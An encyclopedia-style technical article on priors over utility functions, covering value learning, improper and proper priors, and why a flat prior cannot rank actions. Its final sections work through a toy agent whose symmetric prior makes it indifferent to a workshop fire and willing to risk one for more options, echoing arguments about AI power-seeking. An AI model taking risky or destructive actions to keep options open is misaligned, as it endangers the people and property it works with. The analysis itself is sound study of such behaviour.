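# Improper and proper priors over utility functions

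## Utility functions, priors and an agent unsure what it values

In decision theory, a prior over utility functions is a set of weights that an agent gives to different accounts of what it ought to want, before it has any evidence about which account is right. Such weights are useful when an agent must act without being certain of the goal, as when a doctor chooses a treatment for an unconscious patient, or when a computer system's designers could not write down everything they care about. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, allows for ignorance about what will happen but takes the goal as given. Putting weights on several possible goals is the most direct way to extend the theory, and economists, statisticians and AI researchers have tried it.

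### Outcomes, gambles and utility functions

An outcome describes how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about. Few actions guarantee a single outcome, so decision theorists treat an action as a gamble, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The expected number is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability.

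In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent has such a utility function exactly when its preferences among gambles meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never run in a circle. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is as good to it as B. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never reverses its preference between them. The condition on mixtures of A and C also makes it possible to derive utilities from preferences. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

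These numbers carry more information than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and must decide whether to take an umbrella. If she assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the numbers are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it at home. The two sets of numbers represent different attitudes to the risk of getting wet.

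Other changes to the numbers make no difference. Doubling the original numbers and adding 3 gives 23, 13 and 3. Taking the umbrella now scores 13 and leaving it scores 11, so taking it is still better. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive constant never changes an agent's preferences, but any other kind of change can. The zero and the unit of a utility function are therefore conventions, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. These conventions don't affect what an agent with one utility function does, but if an agent has several, the unit chosen for each can affect what it does.

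### Weights on several candidates

Suppose that an agent does not know which utility function it ought to maximise, and call every function that it thinks may be the right one a candidate. Its prior gives each candidate u a weight P(u). If the weights sum to 1, the agent can treat them as probabilities and score an action a by

V(a) = Σ P(u) × E[u | a],

where the sum runs over all the candidates and E[u | a] is the expected u-value of a, that is, the expected utility the action would have if u were right. One of the replies to the online post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* offers a helpful picture of this sum. The agent imagines that a utility function is drawn at random, in accordance with the prior, and that its score will be whatever the drawn function says. With a continuous range of candidates an integral replaces the sum.

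Written this way, the formula assumes that the consequences of an action do not depend on which candidate utility function is right, but sometimes they do. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, describes a customer who is unsure which kinds of cake she likes best, and a shop owner who is good at predicting what the day's customers will prefer and stocks those cakes. Her tastes are therefore evidence about what is on sale. The agent can account for this by calculating E[u | a] separately for each u, assuming that u is right, and the sum keeps the same form.

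Evidence changes the weights. Another of Houlding's examples is a shopper who has often eaten apples and has never eaten a banana. She may look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends, but she has to buy before she can taste. Suppose (the figures are only for illustration) that she gives a weight of 0.5 to the candidate on which bananas are better, and that a friend then recommends the banana. Suppose too that the friend would do so with probability 0.8 if bananas really suited her better and with probability 0.2 if they did not. Those two numbers are likelihoods: the likelihood of a candidate is the probability of the observed evidence if that candidate were the right one. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the weights after the evidence has come in:

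P(u | e) = P(e | u) P(u) / Σ P(v) P(e | v),

with e for the evidence and the sum in the denominator running over every candidate v. For the banana this comes to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. From then on she uses the posterior where she used the prior before.

### Whose uncertainty it is

The shopper is unsure about her own preferences. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls this axiological uncertainty, and separates it from epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the state of the world. The same mathematics applies when someone is unsure what another person wants. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) considered software that has to choose on behalf of a user. (A POMDP is a model of step-by-step choice by an agent that cannot see everything relevant.) The software starts with a probability density over the user's possible utility functions and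 asks her about gambles, which takes time and effort. It revises the density after each answer, allowing for mistaken answers, and eventually decides for her.

In Boutilier's software, the right candidate is the one that describes the user's preferences, whereas in an agent's own prior it is the function the agent ought to maximise. This difference matters less for updating than one might expect, and more for choice. An outsider who only wants to predict what a user who knows her own preferences will do can add up, for each action, the weights of the candidates under which that action is best. This doesn't require adding utilities from different candidates. But an outsider who has to act needs V(a), which does add utilities across candidates.

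An AI system built to serve people estimates what they want, and its designers have it adopt that estimate as its own objective. Its uncertainty about what people want is therefore also uncertainty about its own objective. By contrast, an engineer may be unsure which goal a trained robot has ended up with, while the robot itself may have no such uncertainty. The engineer's probabilities are not the robot's prior, because an agent's prior consists only of the weights it gives to possible utility functions when it acts.

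An agent could find out what it ought to value by looking at the world. Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* illustrates this with a deliberately silly example, in which an agent values eating cake at 8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 in worlds where he did not. This agent has a reason to study political history, because which utility function is right has become a question of fact that it can investigate like any other. Yudkowsky adds that some conceivable observation has to bear on the matter, or the uncertainty does not function as uncertainty.

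### Why anyone would build such an agent

The main reason to make an agent unsure what it values is that objectives are hard to write down. A machine acts on the objective in its program, and Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that this may fit poorly with what the programmers intended. If they are likely to get the objective wrong, it seems better to have the machine infer it from evidence, an approach called value learning. Armstrong (2015) mentions in *Motivated Value Selection* that one way to model this is with a probability distribution over values, revised as information comes in. The proposal goes back at least to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. According to LessWrong's *value learning* page, Dewey argued against relying on plain reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises a reward signal, because the signal can differ from what the designers value. He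 would instead give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions and a probability distribution" over them that depends on its history.

Later papers fill in the details. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a chess-playing agent that does not know at first which positions have high utility. It has a prior over utility functions and treats each reward as evidence about the true one, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner would try to maximise the reward itself. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) scores an agent's whole plan of action with a sum much like V(a), but uses the weights on the candidates that the agent will have after it finishes learning.

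Another hope is that uncertainty about its goal will make an agent safer. Intuitively, such an agent should be cautious until it knows more, and perhaps let people correct it in the meantime. The post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* starts from this intuition and finds it slightly flawed. Whether an agent with a prior over utility functions would be cautious depends on how it acts on that prior.

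### Where the question comes from

The version of the problem best known in AI safety comes from a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in that field, held in May 2014. On 30 May, in *New report* (2014), MIRI announced the workshop's first technical report, a brief note called *Loudness* by Benja Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon (2014). They imagine a very capable AI whose goal is roughly to do what humanity would have decided on if it were smarter and had thought for longer. Even if somebody stated that goal formally, the AI would be unsure what it meant in practice. It would have to decide how to act when different hypotheses favour different actions, and when to stop and find out more.

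The model has a set of outcomes, a set of "moralities", and a probability distribution over possible worlds. Each morality determines one set of preferences over gambles. Each world determines which morality is correct and, together with the AI's strategy, which outcome occurs. A strategy is a complete plan, so it can include asking a human a question and acting on the answer. It can affect the outcome but not which morality is correct.

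Fallenstein and Stiennon object that telling an AI to maximize expected utility is not yet a definite instruction, because many utility functions represent the same preferences and the choice among them can alter the result. They propose combining each morality's probability and scale into a single number, its "loudness". They checked their claims only for finitely many outcomes, and they assume throughout that the agent begins with a proper probability distribution, so they do not consider what would happen if the weights had an infinite total.

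The difficulty was known before the 2014 MIRI note. Houlding traces the study of uncertain preferences to the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot, who introduced the idea of adaptive utility in the 1970s. Their decision maker learns her own utility function by experience, and may sensibly choose an option that looks second-best because of what she will learn from it. According to Houlding, they did not ask what it means to compare candidate utility functions whose units are arbitrary. Boutilier first addressed that question in a footnote to the 2002 paper, cautioning that the expectation over utility functions makes sense only under certain "calibration assumptions". Boutilier (2003) then devoted a paper to the problem, arguing that decisions based on "expected expected utility" are sensitive to how one represents each utility function. The MIRI note added the single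 number and the setting of an AI that has to work out what humanity would want.

### Clips and staples

Fallenstein and Stiennon mention an AI that does not know whether to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe or the number of staples. In a smaller version of their example, an agent runs a workshop and has two candidate utility functions. Candidate 1 assigns higher utility to outcomes with more paperclips, regardless of the number of staples, and candidate 2 does the reverse. The agent can make only paperclips, only staples, or a mixture. The table gives invented figures for the expected utility of each action under each candidate.

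| Action | Candidate 1 (paperclips) | Candidate 2 (staples) |
|---|---|---|
| Make only clips | 1 | 0 |
| Make only staples | 0 | 1 |
| Make a mixture | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mixture scores 0.6 on each candidate, more than the 0.5 one might expect, because the workshop has a machine for each product and wastes less when neither has to run at full capacity. The mixture comes second on both.

An agent that has no idea which of two utility functions is right can give each a weight of one half. Ignorance is harder to express when there are infinitely many candidates, such as one for every possible exchange rate between paperclips and staples, with no upper limit on the rate. A flat prior, which gives equal weight to equal ranges of the rate, then has an infinite total, so it can't be rescaled to sum to 1. Such a prior is called improper. A proper prior has a finite total, so the agent can scale its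 weights to sum to 1 and use them as probabilities.

Two claims about these priors need testing. The first is that an agent cannot rank its actions by expected utility if it uses an improper prior to represent total ignorance about its utility function. The second is that an agent with a proper prior must act on the weighted average of its candidate utility functions, so its actions depend partly on the prior and the scale of each candidate.

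## Why an improper prior over utility functions cannot rank actions

Statisticians routinely use improper priors and often get sensible answers, so an infinite total alone is not a reason to reject a prior over utility functions. But statisticians normally have data before they draw a conclusion, and data can make the total finite. An agent that is unsure what it values may have to act before it has any evidence, while the total is still infinite.

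### Improper priors in statistics

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the mean θ of a normal distribution with known variance σ². She has no idea where on the real line θ lies, so she sets her prior density π(θ) equal to 1 everywhere. The interval from 0 to 1 has weight 1, the interval from 0 to 10 has weight 10, and the whole line has infinite weight.

She then observes one value, x. The likelihood of each θ is

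f(x | θ) = exp(−(x − θ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²),

which falls away so quickly on both sides of x that the total area under it, as θ runs over the whole line, is 1. Multiplying it by a prior of 1 leaves it unchanged, so her posterior is a normal distribution with mean x and variance σ². Bioche and Druilhet (2013), in *Approximation of improper priors*, compare this with what a proper prior would give her. If she starts from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance n, her posterior has mean nx/(σ² + n) and variance σ²n/(σ² + n). For σ² = 1, x = 3 and n = 100 these come to about 2.97 and 0.99, while the flat prior gives 3 and 1.

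The calculation works whenever

0 < ∫ f(x | θ) π(θ) dθ < ∞,

because she can then divide by the integral and get weights that total 1. Lindqvist and Taraldsen (2017), in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions*, point out that the usual proof of Bayes' formula assumes a proper prior, and that statisticians excuse themselves for using the formula with an improper one because a proper distribution comes out. Multiplying the prior by a constant makes no difference, since the constant cancels when she divides.

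Sometimes one observation is not enough. The blog post *Improper Priors* (2016) takes a normal distribution with a known mean of 0 and an unknown standard deviation σ, and puts a flat prior on all positive values of σ. After a first observation of 6, the weight on large values of σ falls only like 1/σ, so the total is still infinite. A second observation, 42, makes the weight fall like 1/σ², and the total becomes finite. The post also warns of priors that grow like exp(x²). On a standard deviation, such a prior stays improper however many observations come in, because each one divides the weight of a large σ by only about σ. (On the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the same prior would become proper after three observations.)

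### Before any data arrive

With a flat prior and no data, the probability that θ is positive is undefined, since it would be ∞/∞. The statistician can still say that if θ lies between −10 and 10, the probability that it is positive is one half. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) identifies the uniform law on the real line with a collection of such conditional distributions, one for each interval from −n to n.

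Lindqvist and Taraldsen review a theory that keeps the other standard axioms of probability but allows the total weight to be infinite. If the prior on one parameter is improper, every quantity in the model has infinite total weight. A quantity with only two possible values must then have infinite weight on at least one of them, and the theory gives no way to condition on such a quantity. Ignoring ties, whether action a is better than action b is a quantity of this kind.

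An improper prior on one parameter also affects parameters that seemed to have proper priors of their own. Lindqvist and Taraldsen illustrate this with a paradox that Stone and Dawid published in 1972. Two waiting times, X and Y, have exponential distributions with rates θφ and φ, and the statistician wants to know θ. She gives θ a proper prior π(θ) and φ a flat one. If she works from X and the ratio Z = Y/X, X drops out and the posterior for θ is proportional to θπ(θ)/(θ + z)³. If she works from the ratio alone, the posterior is proportional to θπ(θ)/(θ + z)². According to Lindqvist and Taraldsen, the flat prior on φ gives every set of values of Z or θ either zero or infinite weight, so she may not condition on either variable alone, and both derivations do so at some step.

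An improper prior causes problems for choosing as well as for predicting. A Bayesian statistician picks the estimate with the lowest expected loss. In the normal example with squared-error loss, that estimate is the observed value x. Before she observes x, however, every estimate has an infinite expected loss under the flat prior, so none is better than another. The statistician can wait for the data, but an agent that is unsure what it values can't always do so, because waiting, asking a question and running an experiment are themselves actions that it has to compare with the alternatives. Evidence may not help either, because some flat priors over utility functions remain improper even after the agent has seen what people choose.

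### The argument

In the earlier example of a workshop that can make paperclips or staples, let a be the action of making only paperclips and b the action of making only staples. A candidate utility function assigns x to the first outcome and y to the second, so we can draw it as the point (x, y) on a plane. An agent that knows nothing about its utility function has no grounds for excluding any point, or for giving one region more weight than another of equal area. Its prior is therefore flat over the whole plane, and the weight of a region is its area. The argument that this agent cannot compare a with b has four premises.

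1. An agent that ranks actions by expected utility prefers a to b exactly when the integral of u(a) − u(b) over the prior is positive. Here the quantity to integrate is x − y.
2. If a quantity is positive for some candidates and negative for others, its integral is the total of the positive part minus the total of the negative part. This has a value only if at least one of the two totals is finite.
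3. Under the flat prior the positive part has an infinite total. In the region where x exceeds y by 1 or more, each candidate favours clips by at least 1, and the region has infinite area.
4. The negative part has an infinite total too, because of the region where y exceeds x by 1 or more.

The comparison therefore comes to ∞ − ∞, which is undefined rather than zero, so the agent cannot even conclude that the two actions are equally good.

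Premise 1 requires only the expected difference in utility between the two actions, which is a weaker requirement than an expected utility for each. The expected utility of a alone would be the integral of x over the plane, which is also undefined.

The argument extends to gambles over any finite number of outcomes. The difference in expected utility between two gambles is Σ dᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the utility of outcome i and dᵢ is its probability under the first gamble minus its probability under the second. If the gambles differ, some dᵢ is not zero, so the utility functions that give the first gamble higher expected utility fill half of the space, those that give the second higher expected utility fill the other half, and both totals are infinite. An agent with a flat prior over all utility functions therefore cannot rank any two different gambles.

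The agent in the workshop cannot rank its actions because it has to subtract one infinite total from another. The problem is not that its weights fail to sum to 1. If they summed to 7, every difference in expected utility would be seven times too large, but every ranking would still be correct, because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant never changes a ranking.

The same result follows without integrals. Adding 1 to the utility of clips in every candidate slides the whole plane one unit to the right. This leaves a flat prior unchanged because every region keeps its area, so the mean of the utility of clips minus the utility of staples should stay the same. But that difference is now 1 larger in every candidate, so its mean should also rise by 1. A finite mean cannot meet both requirements.

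### Averaging over larger and larger squares

Restricting a flat prior to a bounded region makes it proper and avoids infinite totals, but if the region then grows to fill the plane, the ranking depends on how the regions were chosen. Take a square centred at (c, 0) that extends n units from its centre in each of the four directions. The average of x over the square is c and the average of y is 0, so the mean difference is c for every n. The square contains any given candidate (x, y) once n is larger than both |x − c| and |y|, so the growing squares fill the plane for any c, and the limit of the mean difference can be any number. With c = 5 the agent prefers clips, and with c = −5 it prefers staples. If the centre itself moves, to (n/2, 0) for instance, the squares still fill the plane, but the mean difference grows without limit.

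The figures for c = 5 show why a shift of five units still matters even when the square is thousands of units wide.

| Half-width n | Share of candidates favouring clips | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.9% | 5 |
| 100 | 52.5% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50.2% | 5 |

As the square grows, the majority of candidates favoring clips shrinks toward an even split. But the typical difference in utility grows as fast as the majority shrinks, so the average stays at 5.

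Centring the squares at the origin makes clips and staples equally good, but it assumes that they are equally good on average, which is the question the agent was trying to settle. Any other centre where x = y, such as (7, 7), gives the same result, so the result does not depend on a utility of zero being special. An agent that assumed every pair of outcomes to be equally good on average would be indifferent between all gambles. That behaviour is consistent, but the flat prior supports it no more than it supports a preference for clips.

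### Infinitely many outcomes, or an endless list of candidates

A flat prior over utility functions may not exist if there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose an outcome is the amount of wire, between 0 and 1 tonne, that the workshop turns into clips. A utility function is then a curve, and the continuous curves form an infinite-dimensional separable Banach space. Roughly, this is a space in which points have distances between them, sequences whose points get arbitrarily close to one another have limits, and some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. A flat prior on this space would have to be locally finite, meaning that every curve has a neighbourhood of finite weight, and translation-invariant, meaning that adding the same curve to every member of a set leaves the set's weight unchanged. The only weighting that satisfies both conditions gives every set zero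 weight.

For the proof, suppose that some ball, the set of all curves within a given distance of one curve, has finite weight. Because the space has infinitely many dimensions, this ball contains infinitely many smaller balls of equal radius that don't overlap. By translation invariance, the smaller balls all have the same weight, which must be zero because their total weight is finite. Countably many balls of the smaller size cover the whole space, so the whole space has weight zero too. An agent could give up local finiteness and give each curve a weight of 1, but every ball would then have infinite weight, and the agent would lose even the conditional probabilities that a flat prior on the line provides.

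Equal weights also fail to give a definite total when the candidates form an infinite list. Suppose the candidates are u₁, u₂, u₃, …, each with weight 1, and the odd-numbered ones favour clips by 1 while the even-numbered ones favour staples by 1. If the agent adds up the differences in order, its running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If it takes two clip candidates before each staple candidate, the total grows without limit, even though this order also includes every candidate exactly once.

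Using averages instead of totals does not solve the problem, because the average also depends on the order of the candidates. In the original order the running average approaches 0, and in the two-to-one order it approaches one third. If the agent takes one clip candidate, then two staple candidates, four clip, eight staple and so on, the running average never settles and keeps swinging between values close to one third and minus one third. A bound on utilities would not help, since no candidate in this example has a utility difference larger than 1.

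Even weights that sum to 1 can cause the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Pasadena game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on flip n, the player receives 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and pays that amount when n is even. The probability of stopping at flip n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value should be 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. The positive terms and the negative terms each have an infinite total, so rearranging the series can make it sum to any number. A proper prior over utility functions would have the same problem if its candidates' utilities grew as fast as these prizes.

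### Limits of proper priors

Bioche and Druilhet prove that every improper prior is a limit of proper priors, if we can multiply each proper prior by a constant. For example, the density of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance n, multiplied by √(2πn), approaches the flat prior on the line as n grows. Statisticians often justify an improper prior this way. It works well for estimating the mean of a normal distribution, because the posteriors from the proper priors approach the posterior from the flat prior.

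Before any evidence, though, the agent needs an expected value, which the limit does not determine. As Bioche and Druilhet also note, normal priors with variance n have the same flat limit whatever constant their mean is. The limit is still flat if the mean is n and the variance is n². An agent could put such priors on the utility of clips and similar priors with mean 0 on the utility of staples. Depending on the mean chosen for clips, the expected difference could be 5, be −5, or grow without bound, even though the priors approximate the same flat prior each time. In every such sequence, the probability of any bounded region shrinks to zero, so the expected difference comes to depend on candidates with enormous utilities.

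A single sequence of priors can rank the actions without a limiting number. If every prior in the sequence has its mean at (5, 0), for example, clips win at every step. But this preference comes from where the agent put the mean, and another sequence with the same limit favours staples. To choose between the sequences, the agent needs an opinion about clips and staples.

The choice of sequence can matter even in statistics, where data are available. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, consider proper priors made by restricting an improper one to larger and larger regions. If the improper prior gives a proper posterior, the posteriors from the restricted priors approach it for each fixed observation. But the remaining error, averaged over all possible observations, can shrink to zero for one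 choice of regions and not for another.

They also prove that for some improper priors no sequence of proper priors makes the averaged error vanish. These priors have what statisticians call strong inconsistency. The standard example is Stone's "Flatland" problem from 1976, in which the posterior probability of a particular event is higher by a fixed margin than the probability the statistical model gives it, whatever the observation and the true parameter. This cannot happen under a proper prior, because both sets of probabilities must have the same average.

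### Infinitesimal weights

One could also give each candidate an infinitesimal weight, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, so that infinitely many equal weights can total 1. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2011) develops such a theory. It replaces the usual rule for adding countably many probabilities with a different rule for infinite sums, and constructs fair lotteries on the natural, rational and real numbers.

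In such a theory, the expected difference between two actions can have a value even when the ordinary sum has none, but that value depends on how one constructs the numbers. A common method represents each new number by an infinite sequence of real numbers. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, so the method needs a rule for which sets count as large. The rule must count either the even positions or the odd positions as large, but not both.

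In the list where clip candidates and staple candidates alternate, the running averages are 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0 and so on. If the set of even positions counts as large, the expected difference is exactly zero and the agent is indifferent. If the set of odd positions counts as large, the difference is a positive infinitesimal and the agent prefers clips. If the list started with a staple candidate instead, the agent would either be indifferent or prefer staples. The agent's ignorance does not determine the order of the list or which sets count as large. Choosing the large sets also relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that a suitable rule exists but gives no procedure for finding one, so the agent could not in general compute its own ranking.

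Infinitesimal weights may also fail to measure anything definite. According to *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025), the philosopher Alexander Pruss claims to have shown that, for any probability function with infinitesimal values, one can define another that gives all the same expected-utility verdicts. If he is right, even an agent with settled preferences would not have definite infinitesimal weights.

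### Finitely additive probabilities

The statistician Bruno de Finetti defended a different way to keep the total at 1. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their individual probabilities. This rules out a uniform distribution on the natural numbers, because infinitely many equal probabilities sum to zero if each is zero and to infinity otherwise. De Finetti's approach requires additivity only for finitely many events at a time, so each number can have probability zero while the whole set has probability 1.

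Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from axioms about preference. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts, those axioms yield only finite additivity. Savage knew of no argument for requiring countable additivity. An agent whose prior is only finitely additive is therefore not obviously irrational.

But "uniform" has no single meaning for finitely additive probabilities. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) mentions three different collections that might qualify. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2019) give an example in *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities*. If one spreads probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to n, the probability of the even numbers tends to 1/2 as n grows. If one spreads it evenly over the even numbers up to 2n² and the odd numbers up to 2n + 1, the probability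 of the even numbers tends to 1. (When n is 10, this set has 101 even numbers and 11 odd ones.) Both sequences of sets eventually include every natural number. Suppose that in the workshop, even-numbered candidates favour clips by 1 and odd-numbered candidates favour staples by 1. The first construction makes the agent indifferent, and the second makes it clearly prefer clips.

Another obstacle for the flat prior on the plane is that Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié define finitely additive expectations only for bounded quantities, and the difference x − y is unbounded. No extension of the definition to x − y can keep both the uniformity and the ordinary rules for averages. If sliding the plane one unit to the right left every probability unchanged, the mean of x − y would again have to equal itself plus 1.

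A finitely additive probability also fails to preserve the information in an improper prior. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) observes that the standard improper priors become almost identical when normalised this way, because their density is zero nearly everywhere. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove the stronger result that, given a sequence of proper priors approaching one improper prior, one can construct another sequence that approaches any other improper prior and has exactly the same finitely additive limits. They explain that the improper limit describes the relative weights inside the space, while the finitely additive limit describes where the probability goes as it escapes towards the edge.

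An agent with such a prior also violates a principle that many people would expect a rational agent to follow. A probability is conglomerable if every event that has a probability of at least p given each of a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive possibilities also has a probability of at least p overall. According to *What is the plausibility of probability?*, real-valued probabilities that obey this principle must be countably additive. So an agent whose prior is only finitely additive could consider an event likely given each possible answer to some question, yet unlikely before learning the answer.

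### Pairs of actions that an improper prior can rank

An improper prior can still rank some pairs of actions. Suppose the candidate utility functions lie along a line with a flat prior, and two actions have the same utility under every candidate except those between 1 and 4. The first action is better by 1 from 1 to 3, and the second is better by 1 from 3 to 4. The integral of the difference is 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent prefers the first action. The rest of the line has infinite weight but adds nothing to the integral, because the two actions have equal utility there.

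The philosopher Mark Colyvan has defended a rule of this form for choices under ordinary uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his relative expected utility takes the difference in utility between two options in each possible state of the world, weights it by the state's probability and sums the results. The rule can compare the Pasadena game with the Altadena game, which pays one dollar more in every state. Neither game has an expected value, but if one measures utility in dollars, the difference is 1 in every state, so the weighted sum is 1 and the Altadena game is better. The encyclopedia also describes Kenny Easwaran's alternative, which values such games by a weaker kind of expectation based on a weak form of the law of large numbers. An agent with a flat prior could not use it, because the law concerns repeated draws from a probability distribution.

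Ranking by differences gives the agent a consistent but partial ordering. If the differences between a and b and between b and c have finite integrals, so does the difference between a and c. Actions therefore fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two actions in the same group. It may be unable to rank actions from different groups, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that an agent can compare any two gambles.

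The difference may also be infinite in only one direction. The agent can then rank the pair, but the result is strange. Suppose each candidate utility function assigns 1 to a paperclip and r to a staple, with a flat prior over all r ≥ 0. The difference in utility between a thousand clips and one staple is 1,000 − r. Integrated over the prior, its positive part is 500,000 and its negative part is infinite, so the agent prefers one staple to any finite number of clips. It takes clips into account only when the options have equal numbers of staples.

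No real-valued utility function represents such a preference, because any chance of a staple, however small, is better than one clip, so no gamble between one staple and nothing is exactly as good as the clip. *when no price is right* (2022) represents preferences of this general kind with numbers that include infinitesimals. The agent favors staples over clips only because of how it set up its candidate utility functions. If it had fixed the value of a staple at 1 and put the flat prior on the value of a clip, it would have given up any number of staples for a single clip.

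All these comparisons depend on limiting the candidates. The agent may consider only a line of candidates, or only positive values for staples. It may also shrink the scale of the candidates quickly enough to keep every integral finite, in which case Fallenstein and Stiennon's loudness, which combines weight with scale, has a finite total. Total ignorance allows no such limits. With finitely many outcomes and every utility function allowed, some candidates favor each of any two different gambles, and the total on each side is infinite.

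## Proper priors that are meant to express ignorance

A flat prior over utility functions counts every preference infinitely many times. In the workshop, the points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (8, 7) all describe an agent that prefers paperclips to staples, because adding a constant to both utilities or multiplying both by a positive number doesn't change the preference. If each preference counted only once, the total weight might be finite, and a proper prior could then treat all preferences alike.

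### The sphere of preferences

With n outcomes, a utility function is a list of n numbers. Subtracting the mean from every number removes the arbitrary constant and makes the numbers sum to 0. Dividing every new number by the square root of the sum of their squares then removes the scale and makes the squares sum to 1. Two utility functions now give the same list exactly when they express the same preferences over gambles. The procedure leaves out only complete indifference, for which subtracting the mean gives all zeros.

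These lists form a sphere. With two outcomes, it is just two points, one for preferring clips and one for preferring staples. With three outcomes, as when the workshop can also make drawing pins, it is a circle. With four, it is the surface of an ordinary ball, and each further outcome adds a dimension. Because a sphere has a finite area, the agent can weight each region by its area and scale the total to 1. This gives the uniform distribution on the sphere, which is a proper prior.

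Under this prior, every outcome has the same expected utility. Each point on the sphere has an opposite point with every preference reversed. The uniform distribution weights the two equally, so their utilities cancel and every outcome has a mean utility of 0. Every gamble over these outcomes therefore also has an expected utility of 0, and the agent is indifferent between all gambles.

Any prior that treats outcomes interchangeably gives every gamble the same expected utility, provided the outcomes have expected utilities. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls a distribution over utility functions symmetric if swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely an assignment is. For example, a utility function that gives clips 0.9 and staples 0.2 is exactly as likely as the same function with those two values swapped. Tarsney uses the definition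 to represent an observer's ignorance of an AI agent's goals, but it suits an agent's ignorance of its own goals equally well. Under a symmetric prior, clips and staples must have the same expected utility, if they have one at all, because swapping them leaves the prior unchanged. The same is true of any two outcomes, so if each has mean utility m, every gamble has expected utility Σ pᵢm = m.

The choice of scale doesn't matter here, as long as the scale also treats outcomes alike. For example, the agent would still be indifferent if we divided each list by the gap between its best and worst outcomes.

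Total indifference may be appropriate for an agent that knows nothing, but it means the agent has no reason to avoid burning the workshop down, because it assigns a fire the same expected utility as any other outcome.

### Splitting an outcome

The uniform distribution on the sphere also depends on how one lists the outcomes. Suppose the agent begins with two outcomes, clips and staples, and then distinguishes steel clips from brass ones. The probability that staples are best falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Only two points on the new circle of preferences give steel and brass clips the same utility. The old prior put all its weight on those points, but the new one gives them zero weight, so the agent is now certain that it cares about the metal.

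It might try to avoid this by using the finest possible description, but that description could have infinitely many outcomes, and then no uniform distribution on the sphere exists. With n outcomes, the squares of the utilities sum to 1, so by symmetry each utility has a mean square of 1/n. With infinitely many outcomes, the mean squares would still have to be equal and sum to 1, which is impossible because infinitely many equal nonnegative numbers sum to either zero or infinity.

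Other symmetric priors exist for infinite lists. The agent could suppose that each outcome's utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This prior is proper, and it makes the agent indifferent between all gambles, since each has an expected utility of 1/2. But the agent could equally suppose that the draws come from a distribution with nearly all its weight close to 0. An ignorant agent has no reason to choose one prior over the other, and the choice can affect what it does once it expects to learn.

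### What changes when the agent expects to learn

Suppose the agent can keep k outcomes open until it finds out its utility function, and that the utilities are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. It will then pick the best of the k. The best one has a utility below t only if all k do, which has probability tᵏ. The density of the best utility is therefore ktᵏ⁻¹, and its mean is

∫₀¹ t × ktᵏ⁻¹ dt = k/(k + 1).

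Committing to one outcome now is worth 1/2. Keeping two open is worth 2/3, keeping three open is worth 3/4, and keeping ten open is worth 10/11. Going from k options to k + 1 adds 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), so each new option adds a positive amount, but less than the one before.

The agent will therefore take risks to gain options. Suppose the workshop can make two products, and a new process would allow a third but would start a fire with probability q. The new process is worth (1 − q) × 3/4 + q × 1/2. This exceeds 2/3, the value of keeping the current process, whenever q is below 1/3, so the agent accepts nearly a one-in-three chance of losing the workshop to have a third product to choose from.

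These figures depend on the uniform distribution and on the agent being certain to learn before it chooses. If it learns in time only with probability r, keeping k outcomes open is worth r × k/(k + 1) + (1 − r)/2, which is 1/2 when r is 0. The preference for options holds more generally. On the circle of preferences among three outcomes, for example, a single outcome is worth 0, keeping two open is worth about 0.45, and keeping all three open is worth about 0.68. Tarsney observes that free information never reduces the set of gambles available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore it.

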